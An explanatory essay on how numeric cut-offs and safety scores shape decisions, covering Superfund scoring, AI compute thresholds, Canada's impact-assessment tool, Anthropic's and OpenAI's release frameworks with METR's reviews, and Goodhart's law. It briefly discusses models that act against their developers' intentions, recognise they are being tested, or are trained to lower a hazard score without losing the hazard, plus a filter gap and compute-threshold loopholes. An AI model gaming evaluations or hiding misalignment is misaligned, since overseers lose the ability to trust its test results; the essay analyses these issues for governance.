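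In 1990 EPA revised nearly every factor in the system. It tested the new version on 110 sites, looked for the new score equivalent to the old cut-off, decided it had too little information to justify a change, and kept 28.50. The cut-off remains in use, as EPA's *Regulatory Context of the HRS* confirms, although the agency reached the target of 400 sites more than forty years ago. In 1990 it expected to add about 100 sites a year, but since 1991 it has added 17 a year on average. By the early 1990s some states also used the scores to rank their own sites, and EPA's regional offices used them as a starting point when deciding which listed sites to study first.

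AI safety grades can have a similar basis. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs a safety test called AILuminate, gives chatbots one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the grades are generally relative to the two safest of the small models that are free to download. A chatbot graded "Good" is about as safe as those two models on this test. If they had been safer, the same answers could have earned a lower grade.

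### Computation as a stand-in for danger

The best-known cut-offs in AI law are based on how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

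Both figures come from late 2023. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, a leading model that year, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European threshold covered the leading models of the day, while the American one was above every model then known to the public. Policymakers seem to have set each threshold according to which models it would cover, because nobody could say how many operations make a model dangerous. That looks more like the Superfund method than the aviation rule of one failure in a billion flight-hours.

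California's law on frontier models, SB 53, signed in September 2025, adopted the American threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test of whether a company can handle the paperwork rather than of how dangerous its model is. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A model that slowly did a little harm to millions of people would not meet that definition. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, whereas Congress required no such review for the figure of 400.

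Critics of these cut-offs mostly point out that a developer can build a powerful model without crossing them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists four techniques from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- A developer can fine-tune a smaller model that someone has already trained, which often takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation.
- It can reuse parts of existing models.
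- It can enlarge an existing model instead of training a large one from scratch.
- It can spend more computation when people use the model, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best.

Inference scaling, which means using more computation when a model is run, needs no extra training. In Ansari's example, an ability would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in a model that compensates with more computation as it works. The second model's training would fall below both the European and the American thresholds. The laws and codes that Ansari surveyed place no duties on this later computation.

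The loophole is limited because many techniques for using extra computation reach a plateau, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) pointed out. A model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times its usual computation might not have been able to use most of it. The paper suggested that the law cover models above 10²⁶ operations, and also models above about 10²⁴ that had been trained to benefit from longer reasoning. That would close some of the gap, but regulators would have to judge which training counts, and a computation limit is attractive because it avoids such judgments.

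Fixed computation thresholds also become outdated. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, so models at the same threshold become more capable over time. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders such as Pistillo, who helped to catalogue the loopholes, accept much of this criticism and argue that regulators should use thresholds alongside tests of what models can do. Ansari also treats them as a useful first filter.

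Limits based on a model's abilities would in principle follow the danger more closely, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many of the thresholds proposed for cyber-attacks are only weakly connected to evidence.

### Tiers and points

The AI Act also sorts uses of AI into four tiers, without scoring them: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Legislators banned some uses and listed others, such as credit scoring, as high-risk, so a careful credit model and a careless one fall into the same tier. The tiers don't indicate how much worse "high" is than "limited".

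Once such a list exists, other people can base scores on it. Yu and colleagues describe a benchmark, AIR 2024, whose makers matched its severity levels to the Act's tiers and drew its categories from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. They consider this better than relying on a researcher's private opinion, and it probably is. But people who read the benchmark's results will see the outcome of a legislative bargain presented as a measurement.

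Any Canadian federal department that wants to automate an administrative decision has to fill in a questionnaire, and the total points place the system in one of four levels. The May 2026 version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A risk score of up to 25 per cent of the maximum is Level I, up to 50 per cent is Level II, up to 75 per cent is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

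The measures count in an all-or-nothing way. If a department earns less than 80 per cent of the mitigation points, they have no effect on its score. If it earns 80 per cent or more, it takes 15 per cent off the raw risk score. Consider a system with 132 risk points out of 169, or 78 per cent:

- With 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79.2 per cent), its score stays at 78 per cent, which is Level IV.
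- With 62 points (80.5 per cent), its score is 0.85 × 78, or about 66 per cent, which is Level III.

Someone who read the rule as deducting 15 percentage points would get 63 per cent, which is also Level III. One point for, say, a better record of consultations moves the system down a level. The first 61 points had no effect on its level, and the remaining 15 would have none either. The discount also changes the level of only some systems. Level IV systems drop to Level III if their raw score is below about 88 per cent, while a system at 70 per cent stays in Level III with or without the discount.

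The level determines, among other duties, what kind of peer review the system needs and how much people must be involved in its decisions. The score therefore determines how much human judgment later cases will receive. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists one system for handling benefit claims that had 30 risk points and was placed in Level I, which required no peer review and no notice to the people affected.

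The weights reflect judgments that few applicants will ever see. The twenty questions about a system's effects on people's rights, health, finances and surroundings are worth at most 52 points, while the sixteen questions about the data it uses are worth 55. The Canadian government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so missing information makes a system look safer and raises the risk of overlooking a harmful one. EPA did the opposite in its first look at a waste site. To avoid missing a dangerous site, it filled gaps with cautious assumptions so that the early score would be at least as high as the later one.

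In the tool's favour, the government developed it in the open, and departments have to publish their final answers, so an outsider can find the 61 or the 62 and ask about it. The step at 80 per cent also gives departments a reason to take nearly all the measures instead of just the easy half. The officials who run the tool call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, and have changed its scoring formula over the years. Revising the formula is better than keeping a number for forty years, but a Level III from one year may not match a Level III from another.

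### Who can make an exception

When a cut-off decides outcomes automatically, the only discretion left belongs to the people who can grant exceptions. In the Superfund programme, each state may nominate one site regardless of its score, and about two-thirds of states had done so by 1992. A federal health agency can also put a site forward by issuing a health advisory. Both routes only add sites to the list, so the designers evidently worried more about missing a dangerous site than about listing a harmless one.

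The AI Act allows exceptions in both directions to its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It can argue at the same time that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, and the Commission can reject arguments it finds insufficiently supported.

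In the other direction, the Commission can designate models below the line on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it must apply criteria in an annex to the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a summary of the procedure, a provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission can also move the line itself or add other indicators.

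Officials have to make judgments even to apply the basic definitions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes their example of a model that passes this mark but isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. The guidelines also partly close a loophole by counting a compressed version of a large model as general-purpose if the original was, as Technology's Legal Edge noted in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

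Under the Act, a provider can largely decide for itself that its system is not high-risk, even in a listed field, if the system does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people. The Virginia and Kentucky studies suggest that a system's influence is hard to predict. Economists needed thousands of court records to find out how far a score had influenced judges, and a company that sells a system has an incentive to conclude that people will treat its output only as advice.

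Canada's tool leaves the least room for argument. A department can change its system's level only by completing a new assessment with updated information, so officials who disagree with the result have a reason to recheck their answers.

### The case for a crude public line

A cut-off can be worth having even if its exact position is arbitrary, partly because it is easy to apply. The Commission's guidelines describe estimating training computation as "straightforward for providers", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A limit on dangerous abilities would first require agreement on how to measure them, and Yu and colleagues give good reasons to expect that agreement to take a while.

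A published cut-off is also predictable, so a company planning a model can find out in advance which duties it and its rivals will face. When owners of waste sites challenged the scoring system, a federal appeals court ruled in 1985 that they had sued too late and that the system was reasonable in any case (ELR's *Eagle-Picher Indus. v. EPA* (1985) summarises the decision). EPA argued that the cut-off let it set priorities and get on with studying sites. With thousands of candidate sites and little information about most of them, debating each one from scratch might have taken the agency years.

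The 10²⁵ threshold also makes it harder to lobby for favours in individual cases. An official who decides each case on its merits can favour a well-connected company, and suspicion of such favours drove the Army engineers to their cost-benefit ratio. Some of the pressure will move elsewhere, though, because companies can lobby while legislators are choosing the number and dispute the inputs afterwards. By early 1991 EPA had proposed and then dropped 79 waste sites, in most cases because a revised score fell below 28.50 or because the site came under another law. Those revisions may all have been correct, but an owner whose site scored 29 had much more reason to pay for new measurements than an owner whose site scored 60.

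The defence works better for cases above the cut-off than for those below it. EPA studies a listed site in detail before it decides on any cleanup, so experts can notice that a site with a score of 30 is harmless. A provider whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train can present its evidence to the Commission. When a site scores 28 or a model's training takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nobody has to look again, and a mistake comes to light only if a state, a scientific panel or the regulator looks for it.

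## Do evaluation scores decide which AI models are released?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusually full record of what it did when its models came close to its own limits. Twice it acted against a test result. In May 2025 it added safeguards to a model that had scored below the threshold for needing them. In February 2026 it decided that a model had not reached a threshold, although one of the model's scores was slightly too high to rule that out. The scores had some influence both times, but people at Anthropic made the decisions.

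### The if-then design

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first frontier safety framework. Anthropic (2026) called the policy's promises "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Each one described a capability threshold in words, and the company used tests as a proxy for the dangerous ability so that it could compare the results with a cutoff. A model that crossed the threshold needed safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

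Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the ordinary level, and ASL-3 was stricter. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

The policy appeared to bind the company tightly. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund read this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic also hoped the rule would motivate its engineers to build the safeguards, since they could not launch a model without them. Anthropic credits the rule with pushing it to develop more accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse.

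But the threshold described an ability and the tests produced numbers, so somebody had to judge whether a given number showed that ability. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that the company had fallen short of its own rules in four small ways. The first policy had called for a safety margin, so that a model that passed the tests would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. In one area of risk, the tests were not designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not give confident ones. It also finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Anthropic judged that these lapses had not made its models noticeably more dangerous and concluded that the policy needed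 more flexibility.

### May 2025: safeguards for a model below the line

The test that came closest to triggering ASL-3, described in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), measured how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to write a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte then graded. One group had only the internet, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The average score was 25 per cent for the internet-only group, 42 per cent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for the group with the stronger Claude Opus 4.

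Anthropic divided each result by the internet group's score to get a measure it calls uplift. Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70 and Opus 4 had 2.53. The threshold for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards was 2.8, so by this measure alone neither model needed them.

An uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 per cent (2.8 × 25). Anthropic reported a score of 63 per cent for Opus 4, give or take 13 points. That range, 50 to 76 per cent, includes 70, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Sonnet 4's range reached only 53 per cent. Every participant made mistakes that would have made the plan fail, which suggests that even the Opus 4 group was some way from producing a weapon.

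Anthropic said it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, and switched them on. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The company used the score as evidence to help distinguish the two models, and treated the uncertainty around it as a reason for caution.

This is probably the best case of the policy working as its designers hoped, but caution also placed a fairly small burden on the company. Anthropic later said that it had managed ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The company could also change what the safeguards had to achieve. In the same month it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders in general. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic called the revision minor.

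### February 2026: sixteen members of staff

The next difficult threshold concerned AI that does AI research. If models could replace researchers, AI might advance much faster than anyone could manage. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to assess whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic had to publish an explanation of how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

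By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, most of the tests had saturated, meaning that the model passed nearly everything. A saturated test cannot distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is far better. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the ceiling on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 cutoff below which Anthropic could rule out the threshold. The test's designer had set that cutoff by judgment. One published benchmark had not saturated, and the model solved about 21 of its 45 hardest software problems.

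Because its tests gave so little help, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Staff said it could not manage a vague, week-long task and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it increased their own productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100.

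METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, reviewed this argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified a problem with the answers that staff could choose. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40 per cent or at zero. Anthropic used the answers to support a claim that the risk was "very low".

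The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its first line described staff replies as one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached that level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could lead people to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that staff could judge such things well, because it had found in earlier experiments that software developers were poor at estimating how much AI affected their work.

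Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and said afterwards that these employees had been forecasting something different or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected that the company had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it pointed out that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

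In its May 2026 summary, METR concluded that the survey offered "little evidence about the level of overall risk". It nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had brought no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR had reasoned similarly about a separate Anthropic report on sabotage, saying it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. Evidence from public use is sensible to consider, but it was not available to the people deciding whether to release the model.

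Anthropic had partly anticipated this difficulty. It wrote in its log for 10 February that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write sabotage reports for all models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This was much of what crossing the threshold would have required, so the disputed judgment mattered less than it might have.

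### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. According to Williams and Freund, its main justification was a collective action problem, in which less responsible companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards and its rivals did not. In its announcement, Anthropic also blamed a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, since knowing biology is different from being able to make a weapon. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

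Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would serve as a public warning and persuade rivals and governments to act. A warning is less likely to persuade them when the company is unsure whether its model has crossed. The company also said that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards needed for later levels might be impossible for one firm to build. It cited the research institute RAND, which had found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

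Williams and Freund describe another reason. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Unlike the official in the earlier blame example, who faced heavy penalties for departing from a score, Anthropic stood to lose by admitting what its own evidence might show, and it also judged that evidence itself.

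In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic dropped the language that implied a pause. It separated the safeguards it would maintain whatever its competitors did, including ASL-3, from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding public goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports, the company argues in prose for an overall level of risk, such as "very low", based on what its models can do and how well its safeguards work.

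It also replaced the threshold that had caused so much difficulty with Opus 4.6. The new one is met when AI has compressed two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This is a higher bar than replacing an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic had previously used it to define the next threshold up. Anthropic no longer commits to publishing the case that the lower threshold would have required, although it recommends something similar for the whole industry.

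Williams and Freund say they reacted rather negatively to the change at first but grew more positive as they studied it. They think ending the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had always doubted that the company would pause, and by the second version of the old policy, an escape clause in a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same threshold without equivalent ones. Keeping the promise and then using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that each new model added little risk. They would rather it dropped the promise openly. They also value the Risk Reports, because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain its decisions in a more structured way than any other leading company does.

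They also object that other companies copied the old policy and may now copy the retreat without the added transparency. They say Anthropic could have made firmer promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it releases a very capable model. In their view, Anthropic is "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

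Others felt misled. One reader, who had discussed the old policy with Anthropic staff over several years, replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite. The reader could not recall anyone saying that the commitments depended on what other companies did, and thought the text had made them sound unconditional.

Vaguer terms weaken accountability because they make it harder to prove that a company broke its word. Critics of Anthropic's old policy had to show that a model had crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards, whereas they may now have to show that a risk the company calls "low" is really "medium". AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that neither word has a strict definition. But the loss is smaller than it looks, because an outsider could not have proved a breach in February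 2026 either, when the answer depended on a survey of employees.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the research threshold refers to the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, and that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Version 3.2 dealt with who may order an outside review. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Mowshowitz thinks the new weapons definition is too narrow because it covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts.

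### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, raised the company's rating of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Misaligned models are those that act against their developers' intentions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. It raised the rating because it had become less certain about those arguments, and no test score had crossed a threshold.

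The argument behind the word has a mathematical form. Anthropic divides misalignment into a known kind and two unknown kinds, one that would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere and one that would appear only in certain situations. The risk from each is

P(it exists) × harm if it exists × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop

and the total is the sum of the three. Anthropic fills in the terms mostly with phrases. Misalignment that affects behaviour nearly everywhere without anyone knowing is "very unlikely", for example, and the expected harm from the known kind is "low". A reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the phrases, but "very unlikely" could mean one chance in fifty or one in a hundred thousand. Only this part of the report has such a formal structure, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside guide to the argument.

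The section on novel biological weapons does contain numbers, and they explain why the company might prefer words. As Mowshowitz reports them, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make a weapon much worse than COVID-19 at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying the three gives, for a single group,

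lowest: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

highest: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

If there are ten such groups, the chance per decade is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the range that Mowshowitz says Anthropic cites. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so either a single figure or the word "low" would hide how little anyone knows. Mowshowitz thinks even the highest estimate is too small, mainly because the history of laboratory accidents makes him expect more escapes.

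Anthropic also said that its task-based tests of research ability had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It has tried to replace them with harder ones. A new test called CoBench measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's own researchers had met and solved. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model on sale, scored 50.3 per cent, and an unreleased model that the report calls Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. The company left out problems that an earlier model could reliably solve, so for now scores still have room to rise and the results are informative.

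The research threshold in the August report would be met if AI itself doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic changed its judgment, declaring in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate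 of progress". The day before the filing, in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

No score decided this, and the timing gives some support to the company's argument about incentives. Under version 2.2, crossing a research threshold would have brought burdensome duties, and Anthropic resisted saying it had crossed one even when a test result was slightly over the line. Under version 3, crossing means pursuing goals the company had already published in its Roadmap, and Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast. But the models had also improved a great deal in nine months, so the lighter duties are not the only explanation.

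In February, many critics expected a pause to become less likely because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. On 30 November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic began the pause at its own discretion and can end it the same way.

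### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI initially tied release decisions much more closely to scores. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower in every area, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

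OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, removing the two lower ratings and keeping High and Critical. It also stopped tracking persuasion, so the remaining categories were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI can now release a model rated High if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal group of safety staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide. Like Anthropic's old escape clause, the new framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

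The change moved the difficult judgment to a later point. Under the first framework, people argued about the rating, which settled whether the company could release the model. Under the second, they also have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, which the rating does not determine. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had made nearly the same decision in May, for nearly the same reason.

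In September 2026 OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, it said it had relied on its own judgment as well as evidence from tests. The definition of Critical helps explain why. The 2025 version covered a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. A benchmark can count the flaws a model finds in a set of programs, but someone still has to decide whether those programs resemble well-defended systems and how many successes count as "many".

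The Astra decision is some evidence against the suspicion that companies always judge in their own favour. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so applying that rating to its own product was a serious step. But the rating may also have served OpenAI's interests, because it advertises the model as exceptionally good at hacking. One decision can't show which consideration mattered more.

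### Who judges, and what outsiders cannot see

Both companies returned to using human judgment when the tests could no longer distinguish one model from another. Scores have therefore displaced judgment less in these release decisions than the first policies suggested. Both companies could have decided differently, and both could give reasons that went beyond a number, as one would expect from Porter's account.

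The people making these judgments work for the company that built the model and will earn money from it. Anthropic argued about its research threshold while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. When a test still separated models clearly, as the weapons trial separated Sonnet 4 from a model that might need more protection, outsiders could compare the result with the threshold and object. That is much harder when the evidence is a survey, a forecast or a sense that uncertainty has grown. The remaining test scores are also harder to interpret when models can recognise that they are being tested.

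METR has had more access than almost anyone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data and let them interview employees for about 11 weeks. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help competitors move faster, which may well be true. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and said that much of the hidden material had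 several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the earlier review of the February report. It did not do so or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

Outsiders also cannot see why a company holds a model back. When Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, Mowshowitz could only suggest that it might be too specialised, too dangerous or too useful to competitors. The public cannot easily tell how thorough the tests were either. Outside specialists who examined the biological evidence for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, warned in *Review of the CB risk determination* that the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for stronger models, especially as companies have less time to test before each release.

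Safeguards are also hard for outsiders to check. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters with ASL-3 that were meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on the conversations of contractors who gave feedback on the models, because the system had marked that traffic as internal. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. In February 2026, while the filters were still off for these users, Anthropic rated the risk of known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". Mowshowitz notes that the company has since revised a February rating of "very low" in this area to "low". The public learned of the gap in August, when Anthropic chose to report it.

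## What happens to a safety metric once decisions depend on it?

Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge lost most of their value because its models came to pass nearly all of them. That can happen to any fixed test, even if nobody tries to game it. A test can also lose its value because people change their behavior once money, permission or reputation depends on the result. Social scientists were describing this second problem by the 1970s.

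### Goodhart, Campbell and the ways a measure fails

In the early 1970s, British officials hoped to control the money supply by moving interest rates, because past data showed a steady relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held. The relationship broke down soon after they began to rely on it. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that such a regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997.

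In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell drew on American social programmes to argue that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it monitors. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana paid a contractor according to pupils' test results, and the contractor taught the children the answers to test questions. Campbell's law covers damage to the activity itself as well as the loss of information that Goodhart's law describes. The children in Texarkana presumably got worse lessons as well as misleading scores.

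These laws cover several different failures, and each needs its own remedy. One is *selecting on noise*, in which a company picks a version of its model that passed a test by chance. The company whose model scored 62 on a hazard test with a limit of 60 could do this. If its scores vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of three points, a model whose true level is 62 has about a 25 per cent chance of scoring below 60 on any one run. If engineers train ten equally dangerous versions and test each once, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. The company can release that version without anyone having lied, but a second test would usually expose the problem.

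Running the same test again would not help if the engineers had trained the model to refuse written questions like those in the test. Its risk score might fall to 40 and stay there on every run, but the model could still help an amateur fix a failed experiment, which the test doesn't cover. The training would have lowered the score without removing that danger, though the engineers might sincerely believe they had made the model safer. It would take a different kind of test to find out.

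Outright cheating requires someone who knows that the result is false, for example because the company sent the evaluators a different model from the one it sells. Inspectors can catch this, but they can do little when people's idea of the goal changes. After a few years, staff may use "safe" to mean "under 60" and stop inviting the biologists to meetings, though the test might still be accurate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes the statistical and strategic failures in more detail, but a change of goal is mainly a subject for sociologists.

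### Law schools and their ranking

Reactivity is the change in people's or systems' behaviour that comes from being measured. The best-known study of it, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), draws on well over a hundred interviews with administrators and professors at American law schools. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked these schools every year since 1990. For much of that time, its formula gave 40 per cent of the weight to reputation surveys, 25 per cent to selectivity, 20 per cent to graduates' success in finding jobs and 15 per cent to the school's resources.

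Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms that produce reactivity. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. The people who filled in the reputation surveys could not know much about most of the country's nearly two hundred law schools, so the previous year's ranking influenced their opinions. Applicants also used the ranking to choose between schools. A school that slipped a few places by chance could therefore attract weaker applicants, become less selective and deserve its lower place the following year. The other mechanism is commensuration. A school that trained working adults for local practice had once been a different kind of school from Yale, but the ranking put both on a single scale, where it counted as worse.

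In interviews, staff described three kinds of effect. Schools moved money towards what the formula counted, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores and brochures for the people who filled in the surveys. Careers staff spent more of their time tracking down graduates to report whether they had work. Some schools also gamed the formula, for example by moving students with low test scores into part-time programmes that it left out. Many deans thought the ranking was a poor measure of a law school but felt they could not ignore it. The study relies on what staff said about their own motives, and it had no unranked group for comparison because nearly every school was in the ranking. But staff had little reason to invent stories that made their own schools look bad.

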